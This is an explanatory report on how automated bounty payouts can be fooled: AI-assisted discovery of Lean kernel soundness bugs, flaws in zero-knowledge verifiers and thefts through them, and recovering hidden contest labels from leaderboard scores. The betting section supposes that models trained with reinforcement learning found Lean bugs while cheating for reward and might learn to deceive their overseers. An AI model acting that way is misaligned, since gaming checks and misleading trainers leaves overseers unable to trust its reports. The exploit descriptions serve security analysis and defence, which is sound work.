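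Demand may be as serious an obstacle as security. In Khoriaty's thread, Lean users pointed out that colleagues already help one another with difficult steps and grants pay for longer projects. Kyle Miller asked why several people should work on the same theorem when only the first would be paid. Bailey suggested auctioning a temporary exclusive right to claim a bounty. Bailey also thought proofs about software would be easier to price than pure mathematics, because a buyer can estimate what a bug would cost. When somebody asked Fomin in January 2026 about moving TheoremMarketplace to real money, Fomin answered, "I will if anyone finds it useful."

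AI may further reduce the demand for small bounties. Fomin imagined a frustrated Lean user paying a graduate student ten dollars to prove a basic result. Claude Opus 5, working with Lean's tools, proved 68 of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* that were not open problems, with one attempt at each. Buyers with such problems can now try a model first and keep their bounties for what it can't prove.

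## How well do proof checkers hold up when AI looks for their bugs?

A theorem market is only as safe as the program that checks its proofs. During 2026, people began using AI models to help search proof checkers for flaws, and they found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of False. Where the timing is public, a first fix was ready within hours, which is fast for software but too late to stop an automatic payout.

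### From a submitted file to a verdict

A Lean file can contain programs as well as mathematics, and Lean runs them while it reads the file. Mathematicians use these programs, called metaprograms, to add notation and automate routine steps, but a dishonest solver can use them to interfere with the checking.

The next layer, the elaborator, turns the short proof that a person or an AI wrote into a proof term, which spells out every step. Lean's designers don't rely on the elaborator being correct, because the kernel checks its output. The elaborator catches many mistakes, but a metaprogram can bypass it and send material straight to the kernel.

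The kernel then checks the proof term. It can reject a bad argument, but it relies on the term being properly formed data in the computer's memory. Henrik Böving, who works on the checking tool Comparator, explained in Hanson's forum thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026) that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts to run quickly. The submitter's metaprograms normally run in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile one can tamper with the kernel's memory.

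Two outside tools try to make up for this. SafeVerify rechecks the contents of Lean's compiled file with the kernel and compares the theorem with a reference copy. It still relies on the compiled file being properly formed. Comparator treats both the source and the compiled file as hostile. It uses a sandbox, exports the proof as plain text and rebuilds it from that text before the kernel checks it. The payer supplies a "challenge" file with the theorem and a list of axioms that the proof may use. Comparator therefore depends on the payer stating the theorem correctly and on the kernel checking properly formed proofs correctly.

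A payer can also run the exported text through a second kernel, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is another option, but it follows the official kernel's code so closely that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation".

The Arena is a public set of tests for Lean kernels. In February 2026, its creator, Joachim Breitner, reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that writing the tests had already exposed problems in two of them, nanoda and lean4lean. Breitner also wondered what standard kernels should meet. No clear specification existed, so the standard might simply be whatever the official kernel did, including its oddities.

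### A corrupted number and a first AI search

On 4 January, James Hanson posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted. A metaprogram in it placed a corrupted number in memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results when comparing it with another number. Comparator rejected the proof because exporting it as text turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, which broke the proof.

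Hanson thought someone could have used the trick to claim the bounties on TheoremMarketplace, which held only play money. SafeVerify's developer announced a fix five and a half hours after the post. Böving expected other kinds of corrupted data to work too, and argued that the only consistent defence was not to load compiled files at all.

Another member, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone except AI companies should care about a rigged proof, and was more worried that opening a stranger's proof in an editor runs the stranger's code. Böving answered that Comparator was partly meant for people who run automated competitions on a blockchain. Payers who open entries in an editor to read them face both dangers.

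In March the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in proof checkers. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and some in Lean's independent checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. The result for Lean's kernel was a poor guide to what stronger models would find a few months later.

In April, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described a flaw in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. When a program requested a huge amount of memory, the runtime could set aside a tiny space and then read in far more data than it could hold. The flaw was outside the kernel, but the official kernel uses the same runtime.

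### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), played down the danger on the grounds that an attacker had to run a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator blocked the attack.

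A more serious case began three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The "disproof" had no missing steps, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

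*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traces the bug to the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. For nested definitions like this one, the kernel generates a simplified helper type and checks that. If the original mentioned a parameter that its data never used, the parameter vanished from the helper type, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove False.

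The elaborator would have caught the invalid expression, but the false proof used a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator. Comparator didn't help because the invalid expression was properly formed data that remained intact when exported to text.

Nanoda checked the spot that the official kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated bug: it was missing a check on expressions that extract one field from a larger object. The hidden expression was of this kind, so the old version accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in the official kernel. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

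On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. A patched version, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day, with a warning to update nanoda too.

### More routes to False

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. According to de Moura, the search found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught, and led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six as definite soundness bugs. An exploit of one of those would have passed even Comparator if the payer ran only the official kernel.

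Another patch, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), came on 21 August. One of its fixes concerned how the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal. But the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes misses a match, so the result for A and C could depend on what the kernel had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False, both of which Nanoda rejected.

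Nanoda accepted the next proof because it had the same flaw as the kernel. When testing whether an expression was a proposition, both sometimes returned "no" where they should have reported an error. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have this flaw. Their first fix to the kernel missed an older copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the code, which needed a separate fix.

The August patch also dealt with two problems in software that the kernel relies on. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow a counter in Lean's runtime, corrupt the memory and use that to prove False. Older versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, could also give Lean wrong results in rare cases. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the first problem didn't affect it.

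The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (14 September 2026) lists three soundness flaws found through adversarial testing with AI, though these may include the August ones.

The same month, the security firm Trail of Bits published a new false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The firm had found the flaw behind the proof while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both could therefore show that an empty text was not empty.

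The kernel was not at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code needs an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean lists that axiom when a user checks what the proof assumes. The sample Comparator settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only three standard axioms, so they would have excluded this proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

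### Genuine proofs survive the fixes

Fermat's Last Theorem also has a genuine Lean proof, which is from Anthropic and runs to 13 million lines. It and the other AI proofs that Lean has checked remain valid. Each false proof needed a specific flaw and contained something that people could trace, such as a corrupted number, an invalid type or an extra axiom. Once the developers have fixed a flaw, anyone can run older proofs through the corrected kernel, which rejects only those that depended on the flaw.

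*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) counts Fermat's Last Theorem and the forced Navier–Stokes blowup among the theorems that now have formal proofs. Errors still turn up more readily in work that no proof assistant has checked. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

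### One entry can fool two checkers

None of Lean's checkers has caught everything, and each exploit left a different set of them exposed.

| Flaw | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted number (January) | SafeVerify | Comparator |
| Bug 14576 (July) | Official kernel, lean4lean, Comparator with the official kernel | nanoda, once up to date |
| Remembered comparisons (August) | Official kernel | nanoda |
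| Proposition test (August) | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |

A second checker protects very well against accidents. Suppose a proof with an accidental error has a one in 10,000 chance of passing each checker because of a bug. If the bugs are unrelated, its chance of passing both is one in 100 million.

Those odds don't apply to an attacker, who looks for a flaw in each checker and builds one entry that uses both. The chances of an accident multiply, but the attacker's costs only add up:

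cost of fooling both = cost of flaw 1 + cost of flaw 2 + cost of combining them.

In the earlier example of 200 bounties worth $100,000 in total, an attacker could find a flaw for $20,000. If every checker has a flaw at that price and combining the flaws is free, requiring a second checker lowers the attacker's profit from $80,000 to $60,000, still more than the $40,000 from honest work. With a third checker, attacking and honest work both earn $40,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding each flaw to $2,000, it takes 30 checkers to make the profits equal.

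Combining flaws in two checkers takes extra work, because each checker must accept whatever exploits the other's flaw. The Collatz "disproof" did this by putting an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel never checked. But checkers with shared code may share a flaw, and then the attacker needs no extra work to get past the second one. Lean4lean had bug 14576 because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

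Adding more kernels can't fix a badly worded theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misleading version required only that the sum of the primes minus the even number be zero, not that the two be equal, so 3 + 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks on Comparator's public website correctly accepted the proof, but 3 + 3 gave the wrong sum for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

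### Many kernels or smaller ones?

De Moura wants people to build many open kernels and run them against one another. Because Lean writes out each proof in full, a separate program can check it in its own process, without running any of the solver's code. After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input however it arrives.

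Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean puts too much into its kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) defends an older design by Robin Milner, in which a programming language's type system ensures that only a small core of code can create theorems. The system therefore doesn't need to store full proofs. Paulson compares storing them for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

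Paulson also wrote on 30 July that no independent checker, as far as Paulson knew, had ever caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. But two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes found with OpenAI's help, and in August nanoda rejected both exploits of the remembered comparisons.

The case for a smaller kernel has held up better. Several of the 2026 bugs were in the code for inductive types, one of the most complicated parts of the kernel. Carneiro, who had urged Fomin to use a simpler checker, has been working on a proof that lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly. The proof didn't yet cover inductive types when the Collatz bug appeared, and De Moura says finishing it would have exposed the bug. Breitner has built a tool that translates inductive types into simpler definitions, and it caught both exploits of the remembered comparisons.

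Even the size of the code that has to be correct is hard to determine. The Lean user Martin Dvořák had told people for years that Lean had a small core. When they started asking how many lines it had, Dvořák didn't know and asked the forum in *Trusted codebase size* (2025).

Lean's developers are now following both approaches. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, and the new con-leche and con-ron. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Verification has not made con-leche slow. It checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

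Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, producing con-ron, and to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A flaw in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so fooling both kernels is much harder than fooling one. Some circularity remains, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. Meanwhile, Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and working on even simpler ones.

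Size is becoming a problem for all of these checkers. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, 20 times the length of the main library. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale that far. A payer could limit the length of entries, as Proofgold does.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether somebody will publish a convincing false proof within a year. The proof counts only if an AI generated it, it passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the forum. Those programmers must also take at least 48 hours to discover that it exploits a bug or proves a subtly wrong statement. They made the bet after the Collatz episode, so the year is not yet up.

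The bettor who expects such a proof points to how AI companies train their models. Lean can grade proofs automatically, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Models trained this way often find ways to cheat. The bettor wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the Lean bugs while trying to get a reward, rather than because researchers asked them to look. A model that learned to fool both Lean and the people overseeing its training might also be good at deceiving people elsewhere.

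The other bettor, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the experts would notice in time. An exploit has to contain something strange, and Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For instance, if someone writes out the invalid type from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. The exported text can't run code, so investigators can examine it safely.

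Both bettors want soundness bugs to be listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a record published on 20 August, appears to describe the Collatz bug.

An automatic payout may go out before an expert finds the trick, even if finding it takes only an hour. The bettor who trusts the experts also worries that, while people can audit a short proof well, an AI could bury a small exploit in 100 million lines of otherwise ordinary Lean.

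## Does a cryptographic proof that the check was run remove the need for trust?

No matter how many kernels recheck a proof, a smart contract still relies on someone's report that they ran. On TheoremMarketplace, that report came from Fomin. A zero-knowledge proof can remove this dependence. The solver runs the checker and submits a short certificate that it ran, which the contract can verify itself. The payer must then trust the program that verifies certificates and the way its developers set it up. The certificate does not fix flaws in the checker or in the wording of the theorem.

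### How a long check becomes a short certificate

Running a large checker in a contract takes a lot of computing because every computer on the network repeats the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes one minute and the network has 10,000 computers, so running it on all of them uses about 167 hours of computing. If producing a certificate that the check was run takes 1,000 times as long as the check, the solver spends about 17 hours on it. If each computer then verifies the certificate in a hundredth of a second, the whole network spends 100 seconds. When verification takes almost no time, a certificate reduces the total computing as long as the number of computers (here 10,000) is larger than the slowdown from producing the certificate (here 1,000).

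A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, produces such certificates for ordinary programs. It runs the program as a series of simple instructions and turns them into equations, which the verifier tests at a few random points instead of repeating every step. If P is the program, x its public input and y its claimed output, the certificate should show that

P(x, w) = y for some private input w,

without revealing w. In a small example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a program adds two private numbers and publishes the total. A certificate for a total of 5 doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. They could even have been 6 and 4,294,967,295, because the program's numbers start again from zero after that. The certificate covers what the program does, which here isn't quite ordinary addition.

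In a theorem bounty, P would be the proof checker, x the theorem, w the solver's proof and y the verdict. The contract would store the theorem and a fingerprint of the checker, so that a solver couldn't substitute a more lenient checker. The public input can also include the solver's payout address. A bystander who copies the certificate from a pending transaction then can't redirect the money, because creating a certificate for another address requires the hidden proof. This prevents front-running in one step instead of the two needed for commit and reveal. But the payer learns only that the solver has a proof. A payer who wants to read it has to make publication a condition of payment.

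### A theorem market built at a hackathon

In August 2024 a team at the ZK Hack Montréal hackathon built a theorem market of this kind. Devfolio's *Lemma* (2024) describes how users could post theorems with bounties, and a contract would release each bounty for a valid proof. The team compiled a proof checker called proost for RISC Zero's zkVM.

Compiling proost for the zkVM took up much of the hackathon. Proost relied on operating-system functions that the zkVM didn't support, so the team had to change its code. At times two members used different compiled versions of the program, and the resulting certificates failed. The team admitted that the theory behind the checker "flew right over our heads". A certificate could show that their altered version of proost had accepted a proof, but not that the checker was still sound after their changes.

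Lemma sent the work to Bonsai, RISC Zero's remote service, so that users didn't have to run the zkVM themselves. This brings back a trusted party, because whoever generates the certificate needs the private proof and could use it to make a second certificate with a different payout address. Solvers who use such a service would still need to commit to their proof and address first.

### Paying others to make certificates

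Generating certificates often requires specialised hardware, so markets have appeared in which users pay provers to do it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose an auction for such a market in *Prooφ*. Each user states the most they would pay for a certificate, and each prover states a cost per certificate and how many they can make. The auction matches the highest offers with the cheapest provers until a prover's cost exceeds the next offer. It then drops the most expensive prover who still qualified and pays the others the dropped prover's stated cost per certificate.

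In their example, put into dollars, four users offer $10 each, two offer $9 and two offer $1. The first of three provers can make four certificates at no cost, the second can make two at $1 each, and the third can make two at $10 each. The third prover is too expensive for the tasks that remain, and the auction drops the second. The first prover makes four certificates and receives $1 for each. The four users who offered $10 each pay $9, the highest losing offer. Lying about a cost or a task's value doesn't help, because other people's bids set these prices. But some useful work goes undone, because the second prover could have made two certificates worth $9 each at a cost of $1 each.

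A prover can sometimes earn more by lying about its capacity. With these bids, a first prover who claimed room for only two tasks would earn $2 instead of $4. But if the fifth user had offered $10 instead of $9, the same lie would bring in the second prover, raise the price to $10 and earn the first prover $20. A prover who can't see the other bids doesn't know which case applies. Wang and colleagues therefore want sealed bids and limits on how often provers can change their stated capacity.

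Sealed bids also make fake identities riskier, because a prover who submits fake customer tasks to push up the price may lose money on them. Posing as several provers can be profitable, but Wang and colleagues prove that when it is, it never reduces the market's total benefit. Provers and users who collude need to know the other bids to be sure of a profit, but the protocol can't stop all the provers from forming a monopoly. The analysis assumes a trusted auctioneer. It also assumes that participants cheat only when they are certain to gain, so it is much less informative about a prover who is willing to gamble.

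According to Wang and colleagues, commercial networks use simpler rules. Gevulot pays a fixed fee per task, Taiko lets provers set their prices, Scroll pays provers what they bid and partly subsidises them, and =nil; matches buy and sell offers. Their comparison doesn't cover penalties. In Prooφ, provers deposit collateral and lose it if a certificate is wrong or late. That deters provers from submitting certificates that the verifier will reject, but a false certificate that the verifier accepts still earns the normal fee.

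### Choosing a claim after seeing the challenge

Many of these proof methods were originally interactive. The prover commits to some claims, the verifier replies with random challenges, and a false claim is very unlikely to pass challenges that the prover couldn't predict. This exchange isn't possible on a blockchain, so designers replace it with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which both sides compute the challenges by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far. If the prover changes a claim, the challenges change too.

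In March 2026, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported that six systems had left some claims out of the hash. A dishonest prover could compute the challenges first and then choose those claims to fit. In the simplest case, the verifier's test comes down to

av + b = c,

where v is the omitted claim and the challenges help to fix the other numbers. The prover can solve for v, and the verifier will accept it even if the statement is false. OtterSec challenged readers to use two of the flaws to certify a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. In some of the systems, the omitted claims included the program's public inputs or outputs, which is where a bounty would put the solver's address. The flaw could therefore have undone the protection against theft as well.

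| System | Developer | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | a16z | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Nexus | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Kakarot Labs | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Irreducible | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Polyhedra | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Scroll | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Each fix took one or two lines of code, and four teams responded within a week. Rekt's *Default Settings* notes that most of the systems held no live funds when OtterSec reported the flaws, and that Trail of Bits had documented the same kind of mistake in 2022. OtterSec says the mistake persists partly because research papers usually describe the exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave inputs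 out. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they use an honest prover and never try to prove a false statement.

Researchers have kept finding other flaws. Chaliasos and Pham reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* (July 2026) that their AI auditor had found a critical flaw in a library for programs that run on the zkVM OpenVM. People then confirmed that a dishonest prover could exploit it. In October, Succinct fixed a flaw in its zkVM, SP1, that could have let invalid certificates through one of its verifiers, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026), Scroll received a report of a verifier flaw on 3 November and had a repaired version in place a week later. Scroll says nobody exploited the flaw.

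### What faulty verifiers have cost

The first known thefts from live zero-knowledge systems had a simpler cause, an unfinished setup. Groth16, a popular scheme with certificates of only 128 bytes, needs a trusted setup to produce starting parameters, like those in Maxwell's Sudoku purchase. Several people can share the work, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys the secret random numbers they contributed. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that two teams had skipped the last step of the setup. This left two parameters that should have been independent with the same placeholder value, so anyone could forge a certificate.

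One of the teams ran Veil, a privacy service whose users could withdraw deposits without revealing which deposit was theirs. In February 2026 somebody withdrew 2.9 ether, about $5,000, without having deposited anything. The money was later returned. Rekt reports that an auditing firm had reviewed Veil, but that the verifier was outside the scope of the review.

Within days, people used the same flaw to empty Foom, a lottery. zkSecurity, one of whose staff took part, describes this as a rescue by well-meaning hackers and puts the amount at $1.4–1.5 million. Rekt puts it at $2.26 million. The difference may be because the funds were in Foom's own coin. One taker kept $320,000, which Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* describes as legitimate. Since June 2025, eight months earlier, Foom had offered a bounty of about $500,000 to anyone who could break its system, and the flaw had been visible on the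 blockchain throughout.

Larger losses followed in June, from two services that Aztec Labs had abandoned years earlier. On 14 June an attacker took about $2.15 million from Aztec Connect. According to BlockSec, the attack was possible because the verifier and the code that moved the money could process different sets of transactions. A bounty contract would have the same flaw if it verified a certificate for one theorem and paid out on another. Three days later an attacker took roughly $2.165 million from an older Aztec service, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product*. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* reports that the older service's verifier still accepted certificates for an outdated program.

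Nobody could fix Aztec Connect because the team had given up its administrative keys, as Halborn's *The Aztec Connect Hack* explains. Giving up the keys protects users from a dishonest operator, but it makes any flaw in the verifier permanent.

### When the underlying mathematics weakens

A correctly written verifier can also become unsafe later. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in many zero-knowledge systems, "should now be treated as insecure". White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that the researchers didn't explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. One of them, Justin Drake, saw a "material chance" that somebody could drain the privacy service Tornado Cash with a single forged certificate. The warning came a day after Anthropic and OpenAI announced their unnamed cryptographic findings, but White reports no connection.

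Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, and nobody can change its contracts. Two other services that rely on the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $96 million between them. The Foundation advised users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. It said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected.

Bounty contracts could be affected, though. Ethereum's built-in function for verifying Groth16 certificates uses BN254, according to EVM Threat Models. A payer whose contract relies on that function should move the money if the contract allows it. Rewriting the theorem or choosing a better proof checker wouldn't help, because a forger wouldn't need to run the checker.

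### A valid certificate for a false result

A certificate can also mislead even when the verifier, its setup and the mathematics are all sound. In spring 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced efficient quantum circuits for attacking elliptic-curve keys in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. The group, led by Google researchers, published zkVM certificates instead of the circuits to keep the circuits secret. The certified program simulated each circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used.

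Two weeks later Trail of Bits published a certificate that passed the same verifier with better figures. Google's circuits used 17 million operations, including at least 2.1 million Toffoli gates, which take a lot of resources on real quantum hardware. Trail of Bits' certificate listed 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The circuit behind it actually used almost six million of them, but a bug in Google's program left them uncounted. The program had also failed to reject steps that no quantum computer can perform. The zkVM had correctly certified the program's output. Google has since fixed the program, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

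A certificate that Lean's kernel had accepted July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been valid in the same way. Experts exposed that disproof because Kumar had published it and they could examine it in detail. A zero-knowledge certificate would have hidden the evidence they needed. A payer can avoid this by having the contract record the solver's claim first, then requiring the solver to publish the full proof and giving people time to examine it before the payout.

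## How have prize competitions graded on hidden data been gamed?

Grading in a prediction contest works only while the organiser keeps the answers hidden. Contestants have recovered answers from their own scores, from outside copies of the data, and from the order of the rows in a file.

### How the grading works

Kaggle, which Google owns, hosts many of these contests. The organiser publishes training data, where each example is labelled with its correct answer, and test data without labels. Contestants build a model from the training data, use it to guess the test labels and submit their guesses. A program scores the guesses against the real labels.

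Contestants want to know how they are doing, but every score depends on the hidden labels and so reveals something about them. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that hosts therefore usually split the test data in two. One part supplies the scores on a public leaderboard during the contest. The other produces the final ranking, or private leaderboard, which decides the prizes. In a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, 3,600 test examples counted towards the public leaderboard and 8,400 towards the private one.

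Contestants usually receive all the test examples at once but aren't told which part of the test set each one belongs to. In some contests, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle has instead released only a few sample cases and swapped in the real test set when a contestant submitted.

Hosts also limit the number of submissions. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* describe a typical arrangement. Zindi, a platform for African data scientists, sets a daily and an overall limit and lets each contestant choose two submissions for the final ranking. A program does the ranking, but people review the code of the top ten and can intervene before Zindi pays the winners by bank transfer.

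### How a score gives away answers

*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) uses a test set of four examples, each labelled 0 or 1, to show the problem. The contest uses a common score, AUC. The grader pairs every example labelled 1 with every example labelled 0, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the example labelled 1 received the higher guess.

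Suppose a contestant submits the guesses 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and scores 0.75. If only one label differed from the other three, there would be three pairs of a 1 and a 0, and the score would be a multiple of one third. So there must be two 1s and two 0s, which leaves six possible ways to assign the labels.

| True labels | Score for these guesses |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
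| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 |

Only the labels 1, 0, 1, 0 fit, so the contestant can submit them and get a perfect score. A perfect score on the first try would have revealed less, because three sets of labels would fit it.

This trick doesn't scale well. Whitehill proved that the number of label sets that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test set. But many contests use another score, log loss, which is easier to take apart:

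loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct label of example i. Each example adds its own separate amount. A contestant can therefore choose unusual probabilities for a few examples, so that every combination of their labels would produce a different total.

In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) used the reported scores to work out the hidden labels in a real contest, which offered $100,000 in prize money for a program to sort cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle reported the loss on all 512 test images up to five times a day. Whitehill probed up to six images at a time, which have up to 729 possible combinations of labels, and had all 512 labels after fewer than 100 submissions. Whitehill got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 without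 training a model or even downloading the training images.

In the second stage, the organisers added new images, making the original 512 a quarter of the test set. The leaderboard still used only the original images, so Whitehill looked like a top competitor for about two more weeks. The final ranking used the whole set, and Whitehill, who had given all three categories equal probability for the new images, dropped to 225th.

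The new images kept the entry from winning the prize, but it still placed 225th, ahead of almost three-quarters of the field, even though it was made with no information about 75% of the images. The final score included the other quarter, whose labels Whitehill had already worked out. Whitehill recommends ranking contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

### The Ladder

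Contestants can also raise a public score by luck. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Most will be right about half the time, but the luckiest will probably score about 52.6%. The contestant can do better still by combining all the sets that scored above 50% and taking a majority vote on each example. Blum and Hardt show that this raises the public score by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to

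√(k/n),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public labels. On the private labels, the combined guesses are still no better than chance.

Honest contestants also overfit to the public leaderboard whenever they keep a change because it improved their public score. Some of those improvements are luck and disappear on the private leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. The leaderboard keeps each contestant's best published error rate, R, and a fixed step, η. When a submission has an error rate of r on the public data:

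- if r < R − η, the leaderboard publishes r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and this becomes the new R;
- otherwise, it shows the old R again.

If the step is 0.01 and a contestant's best error is 0.25, a new entry with an error of 0.245 still appears as 0.25, and one with an error of 0.234 appears as 0.23. The published error can fall by a full step only about 100 times before it reaches zero, so a contestant who submits thousands of entries learns almost nothing from most of them.

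The guarantee concerns the true error, which is the error a model would make on fresh data from the same source. At every point in the contest, the published R should be close to the lowest true error among the contestant's submissions so far. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the largest gap is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

even if the contestant plans each submission using all the earlier responses. Under Kaggle's usual method, the gap can be of the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's figure by ten but raises the Ladder's by only about 11%. The Ladder needs a lot of data, though, since halving its bound takes roughly eight times as many labels.

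Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from the photo contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically. A few entries in the top ten swapped places, but the differences were not statistically significant. Contestants had barely overfitted that leaderboard, so the test shows that the Ladder would have done little harm there, but it provides less evidence of how much the Ladder would help elsewhere.

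The Ladder protects public scores, but a prize that depends on the private leaderboard also requires the host to keep that leaderboard private. Kaggle once exposed private results through a misconfigured API, according to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*.

### Extra accounts

A contestant with several accounts can get around submission limits, and this also weakens the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when one person controls M accounts, the number of test examples needed to keep the Ladder's error within ε grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten accounts would require roughly ten times as many examples as one.

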